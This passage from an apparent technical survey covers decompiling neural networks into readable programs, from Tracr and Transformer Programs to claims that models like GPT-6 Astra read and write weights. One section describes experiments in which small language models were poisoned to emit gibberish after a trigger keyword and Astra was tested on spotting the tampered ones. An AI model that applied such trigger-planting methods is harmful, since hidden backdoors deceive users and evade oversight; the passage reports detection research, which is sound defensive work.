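The 73% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a decompiler that only recognized common functions could decompile some of the test programs correctly. In a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, and about 5% had exactly the same code as another. The training set is 53 times larger than that sample, so the share of test programs that also appeared in training may be well above 5%.

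Thurnherr and Riesen did not test their decompiler on ordinarily trained weights. They point out that compiled weights are mostly zeros in regular patterns, while trained weights are dense and irregular. The decompiler also had about 1,000 times as many parameters as the largest networks it could handle, a ratio that would rule out using it on large language models. They estimate that a person may need several minutes to understand even a correctly decompiled program of 5 to 12 lines.

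### Making compiled networks more realistic

Thurnherr and Riesen suggest closing the gap with compressed networks. *Tracr* describes a method for making these, which projects the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The method keeps the compiled weights fixed and learns only the projection, by gradient descent. Training penalizes wrong outputs and any difference between what each layer computes and what it computed in the uncompressed network.

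The "x"-counting network needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions to work essentially as well as before. With 8 dimensions, its important variables mostly stayed in separate dimensions, the irrelevant tokens disappeared, and the position variables overlapped. This overlap, called superposition, also occurs in trained networks and is one reason they are hard to read.

A compressed network that sorts numbers reached almost perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original network's (identical directions would give 1). The program stores each token's target position as a category, with one dimension per position. The compressed network seems to have learned to store it as a single number instead.

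The original program is therefore no longer a reliable label for the compressed weights when training a decompiler. The program still gives the right outputs, but the compressed network represents one of its variables differently. A decompiler trained on many such pairs would learn to describe steps that the networks no longer carry out that way. The compressed networks are more realistic partly because nobody knows exactly what they compute, but this also makes them less useful as training data.

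In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded six transformers in RASP that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its elements. Sun and Toneva then used a technique from Gupta and colleagues to make 100 variants of each, with different weights and architectures but supposedly the same algorithm.

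Such variation would stop a decompiler from relying on how Tracr arranges weights. But the variants only had to reach 96% accuracy. The original programs are always right, so a variant with 96% accuracy disagrees with its program on 4% of inputs, which would again make the training labels slightly wrong.

Sun and Toneva compare the internal activations of two networks and their variants to judge whether both use the same algorithm, without trying to recover the programs. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting program scored 0.01. Such a method could help check a decompiler's output, since compiling the extracted program should produce a network that resembles the original internally as well as in its outputs.

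### The claims about weight-space programming

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2, 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that language models are surprisingly good at reading and writing weights, much better than they would expect humans or conventional algorithms to be. Most of their evidence came from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. They called the ability weight-space programming and predicted that language models would soon optimize networks by reasoning about their weights.

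Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that one label covered very different experiments. Some gave Astra only a list of numbers, while others let it write Python code or run the network. The table follows his breakdown but leaves out a few experiments.

| Task | Number of weights | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a trained network plays | 17,000 | Raw weights | 4 of 4 correct |
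| Name the shape an image-generating network draws | 24,000 | Raw weights | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | Raw weights and a recording of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks that play simple games | 20,000 | No tools | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Name the language of a small transformer and find its copying heads | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 correct |
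| Find which of two language models flatters its users | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns from up to 16 texts | 270 million | Python and limited runs | 3 of 3 correct |
| Improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B | 800 million | Python and up to 50 runs | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The last result attracted the most attention. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often got stuck repeating itself. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) considered the effect real and well measured, but thought the change had removed an obstacle rather than added mathematical ability. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. A similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, achieved almost nothing.

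*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit is equivalent to activation steering, a known technique. Astra compared short texts with and without repetition, found a direction in the network's activations that separated them, and pushed the activations along it. The paper also notes that the prompt had named looping as a possible problem. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thought that a competent researcher would have made the same edit.

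The critics seem right that this is skilled use of existing methods rather than a new kind of access to weights, but that may not matter much for decompilation. In the experiment on small transformers, the copying heads Astra found in the weights exactly matched the measured ones in all three models. Maier notes that the method came from published interpretability research. These transformers had learned their weights through ordinary training, so the match is some of the best evidence that a language model can find real components of a trained network. However, finding a few heads of a known type is a much smaller task than writing a program for the whole network.

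### Turning a written network back into Python

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days repeating and extending the experiments. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* reports that Astra's networks for the game Breakout worked about as well as first reported, scoring over 500 points in two of three runs and 307 in the third. A network trained for 500 million steps had scored 25, but that baseline was probably weak, since other researchers have reported 679 for a better-tuned version of the same training algorithm.

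Astra's Breakout network has 20,486 weights, but only 815 are non-zero, and it uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so the units there behave like on-off switches. By contrast, a trained network uses nearly all its weights, with a median size of 0.08 and a maximum below 9.

Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate this network into Python independently. Each had:

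- the weights and the architecture
- the rules and source code of the game
- a specification of the network's inputs and outputs
- permission to analyze the weights with Python, but not to run the network, any of its layers or the game.

The last condition rules out the pedagogical approach. The restrictions were given only as instructions, but another AI agent later checked and found no violations. Astra finished in about four minutes and Opus 5.5 in about six.

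Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, as did the network. Both also contain the same explanation of how the network works. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The bricks have no effect on the network's choices. Astra had described the network's design when writing the weights, so in this case there was an independent record to compare the explanation with, and the two matched.

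The game's source code could have helped considerably, since it shows a decompiler what the inputs mean and which strategies make sense. Goworek and colleagues therefore repeated the test without any information about the game. Both models still produced programs that matched the network in every board situation, though Astra used two to three times as many tokens as before and Opus 5.5 used slightly more. Both worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid, and Opus 5.5 also identified the ball and the paddle.

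The method also worked on bad networks. Two earlier models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had written Breakout networks that scored only 1 and 14 points, and the decompiled programs reproduced those networks' flaws in every state tested. This shows that the decompilers were not just writing a sensible Breakout strategy. The programs were also more faithful than the automata of Omlin and Giles, which corrected their networks' mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol could decompile Astra's network even though it could not write a strong one itself.

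Much of this success comes from the on-off units. Decompositional methods of the 1990s had to assume that hidden units were either on or off, and the units that choose the action in Astra's network always meet that assumption. Its programs match the network even on boards that could never occur in a game. Opus 5.5's own Breakout network uses smaller weights of ±3 at the same point, and exact rules for it hold only on boards that can occur. Even among written networks, an exact translation covered fewer inputs when the weights were less extreme.

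### Tasks without a short program

Astra's networks are easy to turn into programs because they started as programs. Maier raised this objection to the original claims, and Goworek and colleagues found further support for it when they asked several models to write both a Python program and a network. Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 points, but its networks scored only about 31. Its successors learned to put such strategies into weights. Astra's networks score between half and two-thirds as much as its programs.

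Nobody knows a short program that recognizes handwritten digits well. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network for this task without seeing any images. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units, like the networks for the games.

| Method | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Network written by Astra, average of three runs | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
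| Network of the same architecture, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra gave the first layer detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink, and the second layer templates for each digit. The resulting network's accuracy was well above the 10% expected from guessing. Astra did equally well when the digits were rotated by a quarter turn, so it was probably not recalling a known network. But the trained network had clearly learned many details that Astra's design lacked. A faithful program for the trained network would have to include the details it uses, and may be far longer than the program behind Astra's version.

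Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, found a similar contrast for science questions with four possible answers. They let three language models choose the network's design. All three avoided transformers and wrote a large table of facts with a fixed lookup procedure. In one network written by Opus 5.5, the row "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly" led to the right answer to a question about adaptations for flight.

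These tables, which are not a transformer, were the easiest design to inspect. Using only the best-matching fact for each option gave 49.1% accuracy, compared with 50.8% for the full model, and removing one fact changed about one answer out of 3,530. When Opus 5.5 wrote weights for a small transformer instead, accuracy fell to 36.1%, and changing one fact could change other answers too. The most accurate model, at 82.1%, was a small pretrained language model fine-tuned on the same kind of question, so its weights were learned rather than written.

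### Reading networks that learned their weights

The game-reading experiment is more relevant to ordinary networks because its networks were trained. Goworek and colleagues confirmed that Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. Shuffling the weights within each matrix reduced both models' accuracy to chance.

Small samples can mislead here. Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a much smaller model identified all three games it had finished analyzing. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right in only 38% of 132 attempts. It still did better than the 15% it scored on shuffled weights, so it got some information from the networks.

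Naming the game a network plays may require little understanding of what the network computes. Its inputs are the cells of a 10 × 10 grid, with five labeled channels such as the agent, moving objects and rewards. Each input connects to 32 hidden units, so 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights are tied to a known cell and a known kind of object. Goedecke used three lines of Python to add up the size of the weights for each cell, and plotted the result. In Breakout the paddle appears as a line along the bottom, and in Pac-Man the maze is visible.

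The pattern arises because training never changes the weights of a cell that is always empty. Those weights stay at their small initial values, while the weights of occupied cells grow. The picture therefore largely shows where objects appeared during training, rather than how the network responds to them.

To separate the two, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment and asked Astra about each one three times.

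| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | The nine holes, some of them dangerous, and the name of the game | The agent hits a mole by staying still |
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it | The goal on the bottom row and the moving hazards | The ship fires the hazards |
| A shooter on the middle row fires up and down | The agent's row; in one run, the fact that "up" and "down" fire shots | Missed shots come back from the other side of the screen |

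Astra was very good at reconstructing the layout. An early Whac-A-Mole network had learned to use only six of the nine holes, and Astra identified those six. It also noticed that "up" did nothing in the asteroid game. But it called that game Frogger in all three runs, and it mostly missed what the actions did. A program without the effects of the actions could not reproduce the network's behavior. Astra had Python when decompiling the written Breakout network but not here. It might do better with Python, so the two experiments differ in more than how the networks got their weights.

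### Finding a tampered network without explaining it

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could detect tampering from weights alone. They trained small language models with 190 million parameters to produce gibberish after a particular keyword, then gave Astra one of these models and a clean one. Astra could read the weights as text but could not run code.

| Comparison | Tampered or malicious network identified |
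|---|---|
| Clean model and one poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Clean model and one poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless and malicious adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behavior) | 23 of 32 |
| Harmless adapter and one with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning effort |

A guesser would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak. The chance of guessing at least 23 of 32 correctly is about 1%, but the trials reused the same four adapters, so they were not fully independent.

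Astra never found the keyword or described the harmful behavior. In the first comparison, it noticed that some rare tokens had trained weights in the poisoned model but not in the clean one, and took these tokens for the trigger. They more likely came from the random gibberish in the training data. In the second, it mostly concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early, which was also wrong. Astra could choose the right network and still explain the choice wrongly, and scoring only the choice would not have shown this.

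*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) compared several language models on 42 tasks involving network weights, while monitoring whether they secretly ran or trained the networks. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.93 out of 1 on the reading tasks and 0.86 on writing networks from scratch. It averaged only 0.57 on repairing networks, even excluding the four tasks on looping language models. The reading tasks include naming the environment a network was trained in, finding particular attention heads and identifying a concept taught by later training. High scores on tasks like these do not show that a model could write a faithful program for the network.

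### The comparison with KBANN

Written networks differ from trained ones in their parameters as well as their readability. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) asked language models to write networks for 20 unpublished families of games. When the models could design their own networks, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90% of the nonzero ones were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann called these networks "programs in network form".

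In a second setting, where all writers had to use the same architecture, the best writer's networks succeeded in 56% of attempts at new levels. Random changes to the weights, no larger than the first step of a standard training algorithm, removed most of this success, and so did the training step itself. Asking for more robust weights helped against random changes but not against training, because the training steps also became larger. Since gradient descent reaches a network through many small steps, it seems unlikely to produce or preserve networks this fragile.

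Lehmann cites KBANN, a 1990s method for turning rules into networks, as a forerunner. Towell and Shavlik trained KBANN's networks before extracting rules from them, so their results covered at least some learned changes. Astra's Breakout network and Thurnherr and Riesen's transformers were never trained, so their successful decompilation is even weaker evidence about ordinary networks than the KBANN results.

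Testing a decompiler on compiled networks still has some value, because one that failed on them would be unlikely to succeed on harder networks, and M-of-N extraction did work beyond KBANN networks. The Breakout experiment also suggests that a language model can do the work of a decompositional method without special training. A more informative test would run the same decompiler, with the same tools, on a written and a trained Breakout network of the same architecture, and compare the fidelity and length of the two programs. Goworek and colleagues decompiled only written networks, and asked for descriptions of the trained ones.

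## Training transformers so that they convert into code

Astra's Breakout network was easy to translate because its weights already followed a program, unlike most weights learned by gradient descent. But researchers can restrict training so that every network it can produce corresponds to a program. This makes extraction much easier, and the hard part becomes training a network that works well.

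### Regularization before rule extraction

Milder versions of this idea come from rule extraction. Craven used a penalty to pull weights into clusters before applying M-of-N extraction. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) describes two later examples. RxREN prunes unimportant inputs from a trained network before extracting rules. Tree regularization penalizes a network during training if a decision tree needs many tests to imitate it. The number of tests has no gradient, so a second network has to estimate it, which slows training.

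Schaaf and colleagues proposed a penalty that is easier to compute. For a network whose layers have weight matrices W₁ to W_L, it is

penalty = λ₁ Σ ‖Wₗ‖ + λ₂ Σ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries, I is the identity matrix, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms. The first term pushes most weights to zero, so that each unit depends on few features. This suits a tree that tests one feature at a time. The second term pushes the units' weight vectors towards being at right angles to each other, so that they don't all depend on the same features.

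The penalty increased fidelity most on 100,000 hospital records of diabetes patients. Trees fitted to the networks had a fidelity of 81% when the networks were trained without the penalty, 92% with it, and 97% with a variant. On the other seven data sets, the penalty changed fidelity by −1 to 5 percentage points.

The tree learner stays the same, so these gains come from changing the network. As stronger penalties simplified the network trained on Titanic passenger data, the tree's fidelity to it rose from 91% to 98%, and the average number of tests per prediction fell from 7.9 to 2.4. One network for recognizing poisonous mushrooms yielded a tree with a single test, which checked whether the mushroom had an odor. Schaaf and colleagues thought this tree was too simple to reveal much about the network.

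### Transformer Programs

A penalty only encourages a network to be simple. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, imposed strict constraints instead, so that each trained transformer corresponds to a Python program modeled on RASP:

- The residual stream consists of separate categorical variables, each with k possible values. As in Tracr, every variable has its own dimensions. Each component appends its output as a new variable instead of adding it to a shared vector.
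- Each component reads a fixed selection of these variables.
- An attention head has a table that pairs each value of one variable with a single value of another. At each position, the head attends only to the nearest position with the matching value, or to the first token if there is none. It then copies a third variable from there.
- An MLP reads two variables and outputs one, so a lookup table describes it completely.

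A second type of head counts matching positions, like RASP's `selector_width`.

Choosing a variable is all or nothing, while gradient descent needs to make small changes. Friedman and colleagues bridged this gap with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which gives every option a weight:

weight of option i = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The scores s are learned, g is random noise that makes training try different options, and τ is the temperature. Without noise, two options with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 58% and 42% at a temperature of 3. At 0.1, the first gets 99.995%. Training lowers the temperature from 3 to 0.01, so each mixture of options gradually becomes a choice of one. At the end, the method picks the highest-scoring option for each choice and writes every table as a series of if-statements.

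One of their tasks uses sequences of alternating letters and numbers. For each letter, the network has to output the number that followed the same letter earlier. It learned a perfectly accurate solution with two heads:

| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 copies the previous token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| Head 2 finds the number | none | – | none | – | 2 | – | 1 |

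At the last "a", the second head attends to the position where the first head stored an "a" and copies the 1 from there.

The code for the first head is less elegant than this description. It contains no general rule for the previous position, only a table of positions from 0 to 9:

```
if q in {0, 8}: return k == 7
if q in {1, 9}: return k == 0
if q in {2}:    return k == 1
if q in {3}:    return k == 2
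```

The remaining lines continue this pattern up to position 7. Position 9 attends to position 0 instead of 8, which does no harm because position 9 always holds a letter and the second head needs only the tokens that precede numbers. The learned table matches the network exactly but has no entry for position 10, whereas a person would write `k == q - 1`, which also works for longer sequences.

### Accurate programs with hundreds of lines

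Friedman and colleagues then trained networks on the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues used to introduce RASP. They measured accuracy per token and shortened the programs by merging cases and removing code that could never run.

| Task | Maximum length | Accuracy | Lines of code | Lines after shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 8 | 99.8% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count each token's occurrences | 8 | 100% | 324 | 160 |
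| Count the distinct tokens that occur equally often | 8 | 98.4% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 8 | 99.8% | 1,503 | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | 8 | 75.7% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 16 | 99.3% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 16 | 99.1% | 5,406 | 733 |

Most of the programs are accurate, but they are far longer than necessary. A person can write the reversing program in three lines for a transformer with two layers of one head each. The best learned version took 713 lines and used three layers of eight heads each.

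The learned programs also differ from what a person would write. In a sorting program of about 300 lines, one head checks whether the sequence contains a 1 or a 4. A 1 makes the output 1 more likely at the first two positions, while a 4 makes the output 4 more likely at positions three to six. A weighted sum of many such clues determines the output. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading programs for complex tasks as collections of feature functions, each understandable on its own, instead of as a single algorithm. Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules had a similar drawback, because they also kept weights and thresholds.

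Accuracy fell sharply on larger versions of the tasks. With 16 different tokens and a maximum length of 16, the programs were, in the worst case, at least 50 percentage points less accurate than ordinary transformers. Friedman and colleagues investigated the cause using the reversing task, where three networks that started from random choices got only 23% to 24% of tokens right.

They then set the attention tables and the choice of variables by hand, and left training to find the rest. Accuracy rose to 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in the third. With only the MLP's choice of variables left random, it was still 94% to 95%. But when either head's choice of variables or the second head's table was random, accuracy was between 14% and 44%. (Leaving the first head's table random did much less damage.)

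The program language can therefore express a correct solution that gradient descent fails to find. A richer language might make the search easier, but it makes programs harder to read. Friedman and colleagues briefly tried heads that could pair one value with several others, which sorting programs often need. These models performed about as well and were harder to understand.

### Adaptive Transformer Programs

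Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, made three changes to the method:

- Training shifts gradually from softmax to sparsemax, a similar function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero.
- Each categorical head mixes its original table-based attention with attention based on continuous scores. A small network sets the mixture according to how uncertain the table-based attention is.
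- Counting heads also receive information about position.

They reran the original method for comparison.

| Task | Accuracy in Friedman and colleagues | Accuracy in the rerun | Adaptive accuracy | Lines, rerun | Lines, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.8% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 859 | 779 |
| Count the distinct tokens that occur equally often | 98.4% | 66.8% | 91.8% | 586 | 513 |
| Sort | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 945 | 895 |
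| List tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 76.4% | 80.8% | 1,334 | 894 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 1,316 | 1,065 |

The gain of 25 points on the second task disappears when compared with the original result, which was higher than either. The improvement in listing tokens by frequency is more convincing. Programs also became 5% to 33% shorter than in the rerun across eight tasks, and one for classifying questions shrank from 5,520 lines to 827 with slightly lower accuracy. (Lai-Dang and colleagues count lines differently from Friedman and colleagues, so only the last two columns are comparable.)

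The new method was still less accurate on larger tasks. Its accuracy on reversing fell from 99.99% to 83.1% when the maximum length doubled to 16, and to 59.4% when the number of different tokens doubled as well. Accuracy on sorting fell less, to 87.6% in the hardest setting.

The mixed attention also weakens the guarantee that the code matches the network. A lookup table can't represent a head that blends its table with continuous scores, yet the published examples of extracted heads contain only tables. Lai-Dang and colleagues argue that the mixture mainly helps training find better tables, but they don't report whether the code and the network give the same outputs. Removing the mixture lowered accuracy on the frequency task from 80.8% to 75.0%, slightly below that of the unmodified method.

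### The Discrete Transformer

Categorical variables suit letters and positions, but they make arithmetic awkward. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, in which every variable is a single number. An attention head copies one number from one position. An MLP consists of several small networks (sub-MLPs), each of which normally takes two numbers and outputs one. The model's final output is a weighted sum of all the variables. Training uses the same shift from softmax to sparsemax while the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1.

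Zhang and colleagues extract the program in three steps:

1. They compare each attention head with a list of known patterns. One is attending a fixed number of positions back, and the other is attending to the largest or smallest number within a window. If a pattern fits most of the validation data, it becomes the head's description.
2. They record the inputs and outputs of each sub-MLP and run symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data.
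3. They start from the output and work backward, replacing each variable with its description until only the input remains. Variables with very small output weights drop out.

The method combines the decompositional and pedagogical approaches. Friedman and colleagues could copy their tables directly from the weights, but this method fits code to the network, so the code's fidelity depends on the data.

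For one task, the model has to output the parity of the current bit and the one before it. The extracted program, with shorter names, is:

```
prev_a = shift(x, 1)
prev_b = shift(x, 1)
m = 3.57 * (prev_a - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56*m + 0.17*x + 0.10*prev_b + 0.07*prev_a
```

The first two lines come from two heads that both learned to fetch the previous bit. The third line describes the only sub-MLP in the program.

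| Current bit | Previous bit | m | Output | Correct parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0 |

Multiplying out the brackets and simplifying gives x + p − 2xp, where p is the previous bit. This is an exact formula for parity and is much clearer than the original code.

### What the benchmark measures

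Zhang and colleagues tested the Discrete Transformer on 24 tasks with whole-number outputs, mostly from the MIPS benchmark. Its programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of them, while MIPS, which works on recurrent networks, solved 21. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, which MIPS can't process. The selection of tasks was relatively favorable to both methods, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules can't be written with standard arithmetic operators. MIPS had solved only about half the tasks in its own, broader benchmark.

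The four failures were dividing binary numbers by 3, simulating a magnetic field, checking brackets and adding binary numbers. The last two came close, with accuracies of 98% and 99%.

Zhang and colleagues also report each program's typical numerical error as a measure of fidelity, but it appears to measure accuracy. For division by 3, the program's error is 0.469, and the network's training loss implies that the network has the same error against the correct answers. The two figures for the magnetic field also match, at about 10.6. If the reported error measured the distance between program and network, there would be no reason for it to equal the network's own error. Measuring accuracy instead of fidelity makes little difference on tasks that the network has mastered, as in the automaton studies that Jacobsson reviewed. On the four failures, however, accuracy does not show whether the program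 makes the same mistakes as the network.

Some of the successful programs work only within narrow limits. When adding up a sequence, the model receives ten numbers and then produces the running totals one by one. The extracted program adds the latest total to the number nine positions back. This is correct only for exactly ten inputs; with 20, the number to add would be 19 positions back.

The program for running totals modulo 3 has a similar limit. It contains two fractions and no operation resembling a remainder. Its output is within 0.02 of the correct remainder for sums from 0 to 4, the only sums that two whole numbers between 0 and 2 can produce. For a sum of 5, it gives about 1.3 instead of 2. Symbolic regression had only five sums to fit, and many formulas pass through five points. The formula is closer to a compressed lookup table than to an algorithm, though it may still describe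 the network perfectly on all the inputs it was built for.

### Unmatched heads and spare capacity

Some attention heads fit neither of the two patterns. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, these heads never affected the result, either because their outputs were negligible or because no other component used them. The researchers also added two new patterns, one that retrieves a value by its key and one that averages all values so far, and both led to accurate programs. However, they added these patterns for tasks known to need them. If a head on an unfamiliar task did something unexpected and important, the method would have no pattern to describe it.

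The right size for the network also depends on the task. Parity of two bits requires at least one attention head and one sub-MLP. A small model failed on parity of three bits when its sub-MLPs had two inputs, but succeeded when they had three. Four inputs made the formulas for some other tasks less accurate, because there were more possibilities to search.

Spare capacity rarely reduced accuracy, but it made programs longer. Adding the last two numbers took 22 lines with one layer and one head, and 123 lines with four layers of eight heads and eight sub-MLPs each. Many of the extra components did the same thing, such as fetching the previous number. A penalty on the output weights removed most of this duplication in a medium-sized model with four layers, four heads and four sub-MLPs:

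| Task | Lines without penalty | Lines with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Add the last two numbers | 78 | 22 |
| Parity of the last two bits | 85 | 42 |
| Simulate a spring | 96 | 34 |

Program length therefore depends on the size of the network as well as the difficulty of the task, much as it does in translations with one formula per dimension. Here a simple penalty largely solves the problem, at least for tasks with a known short solution.

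### Fidelity to which network?

Fidelity here depends on whether the code matches the constrained network and whether the constrained network matches the ordinary transformer it would replace.

Constrained training does very well on the first question. A Transformer Program's code gives the same output as its network on every input the network can take, so it reproduces all the network's mistakes. TREPAN's promoter tree repeated only 40% of its network's errors. An exact program also lets people investigate these mistakes with ordinary software tools. For example, Friedman and colleagues traced how a program distinguishes places from organizations in news articles. One of its heads copies a category of the previous word, and a category that includes "at" and "In" makes the program more likely to label the current word a place. The Discrete Transformer's code probably matches its network almost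 exactly on typical data when the network has learned the task, but the match hasn't been measured in other cases.

Researchers have hardly studied the second question. None of the three papers reports how often a constrained model agrees with an ordinary one on individual inputs, and the Discrete Transformer paper includes no comparison with an ordinary transformer. The other two compare performance on language tasks. In the table below, "2023" refers to Friedman and colleagues and "2025" to Lai-Dang and colleagues. The simple baselines ignore word order and context. Scores are accuracies, except for names, which are scored by F1, a combination of the share of names found and the share of labels that are correct.

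| Task | Simple baseline | Ordinary transformer, 2023 / 2025 | Transformer Program, 2023 / 2025 | Adaptive, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing names | 66.2 | 70.5 / 66.6 | 76.1 / 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Question type | 74.8 | 88.6 / 83.4 | 85.6 / 84.2 | 83.6 |
| Movie reviews | 77.8 | 77.2 / 75.9 | 77.9 / 77.1 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective | 92.6 | 92.3 / 90.9 | 93.0 / 92.3 | 90.4 |
| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 / 89.1 | 90.8 / 90.3 | 90.0 |

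In these figures, the constraints barely reduce accuracy, but the ordinary transformers were small, and on movie reviews and subjectivity, neither kind of model did much better than counting words. The result for question types also depends on the baseline, since the ordinary transformer was 3 points ahead in 2023 and slightly behind in 2025. On the larger algorithmic tasks, which are a harder test, the gap reached 50 points or more in 2023. Lai-Dang and colleagues narrowed it and report an advantage over ordinary transformers on sorting, but their accuracy on reversing was still only 59.4%.

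There is no figure for text generation, and Lai-Dang and colleagues note that their method has no mechanism for it. Zhang and colleagues say that a Discrete Transformer may need more layers as inputs get longer, because each head copies from only one position. Weight-sparse language models are a less restrictive alternative, since they keep most weights at zero but otherwise allow continuous computation.

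Similar accuracy would not show that a constrained model works the same way as an ordinary one. On question types in 2023, the two models could have disagreed on up to 25.8% of questions. They could also reach the same answers in different ways, as Zhang and colleagues showed with the task of finding the larger of the last two numbers. With sub-MLPs, the network computed the answer as p + ReLU(x − p), where x is the current number and p the previous one. Without sub-MLPs, an attention head learned to select the larger number directly. The algorithm depended on the architecture, so neither program shows how an ordinary transformer does this task.

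Constrained training therefore fails Craven's standard for model coverage, because it cannot be applied to transformers already in use. It is most promising where people can choose the model from the start, the task is small, and an exact description is worth some loss of accuracy. To explain an existing transformer, researchers need a method that starts from its trained weights, as decompilation into D-RASP does.

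## Decompiling ordinarily trained transformers

Huang and colleagues start with a transformer trained in the usual way, with no constraint to make it readable. Their method rewrites the whole network as an exact but usually enormous program, then removes the unnecessary parts. To their knowledge, it is the first method to convert ordinarily trained transformers to RASP. They tested it on small transformers modeled on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each trained on a single task such as sorting a list or matching brackets.

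### The D-RASP language

D-RASP is short for Decompiled RASP. Each of its ordinary variables holds a vector at every position. A program starts with two of them. As in Tracr, `token` has one entry for each item in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token at that position and 0s elsewhere. `pos` records the position in the same way. Four operations build on these variables:

- `select` scores pairs of positions. The score for position i attending to position s is q(i)ᵀ A k(s), where q and k are variables and A is a matrix stored in the program. If both variables have a single 1, this looks up one entry of A. A simpler form scores position s alone.
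- `aggregate` adds up any number of these score tables, applies softmax and averages a variable over the current and earlier positions. Without any scores, all positions count equally.
- `element_wise_op` applies any function to the variables at one position.
- `project` turns a variable into a score for each possible next token. The program adds these scores together to make its prediction.

D-RASP keeps the continuous softmax weights, so the first translation doesn't have to sort them into categories the way quantization sorts a recurrent network's states.

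### From weights to an exact program

In the first layer, the residual stream at position i is E·token(i) + P·pos(i), where the matrices E and P hold a learned vector for each token and each position. An attention head with query matrix Q and key matrix K scores a pair of positions as follows:

score(i, s) = (E·token(i) + P·pos(i))ᵀ QᵀK (E·token(s) + P·pos(s))

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and each becomes a `select` operation, or selector.

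| Selector | Variable at current position i | Variable at position s | Matrix A |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | token | token | EᵀQᵀKE |
| s2 | token | pos | EᵀQᵀKP |
| s3 | pos | token | PᵀQᵀKE |
| s4 | pos | pos | PᵀQᵀKP |

The matrix for s1 has a row and a column for each token, however wide the transformer is. For example, one entry might give the score for an "o" attending to a "b". D-RASP so avoids the formulas for individual dimensions that made earlier translations depend on width.

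The head uses its attention weights to average both kinds of information, so the program needs two more lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
```

The translation treats later layers the same way. Each variable corresponds to one path through the network, such as the path of token information through a head in the first layer and then a head in the second. An MLP is not linear, so its output starts a new path.

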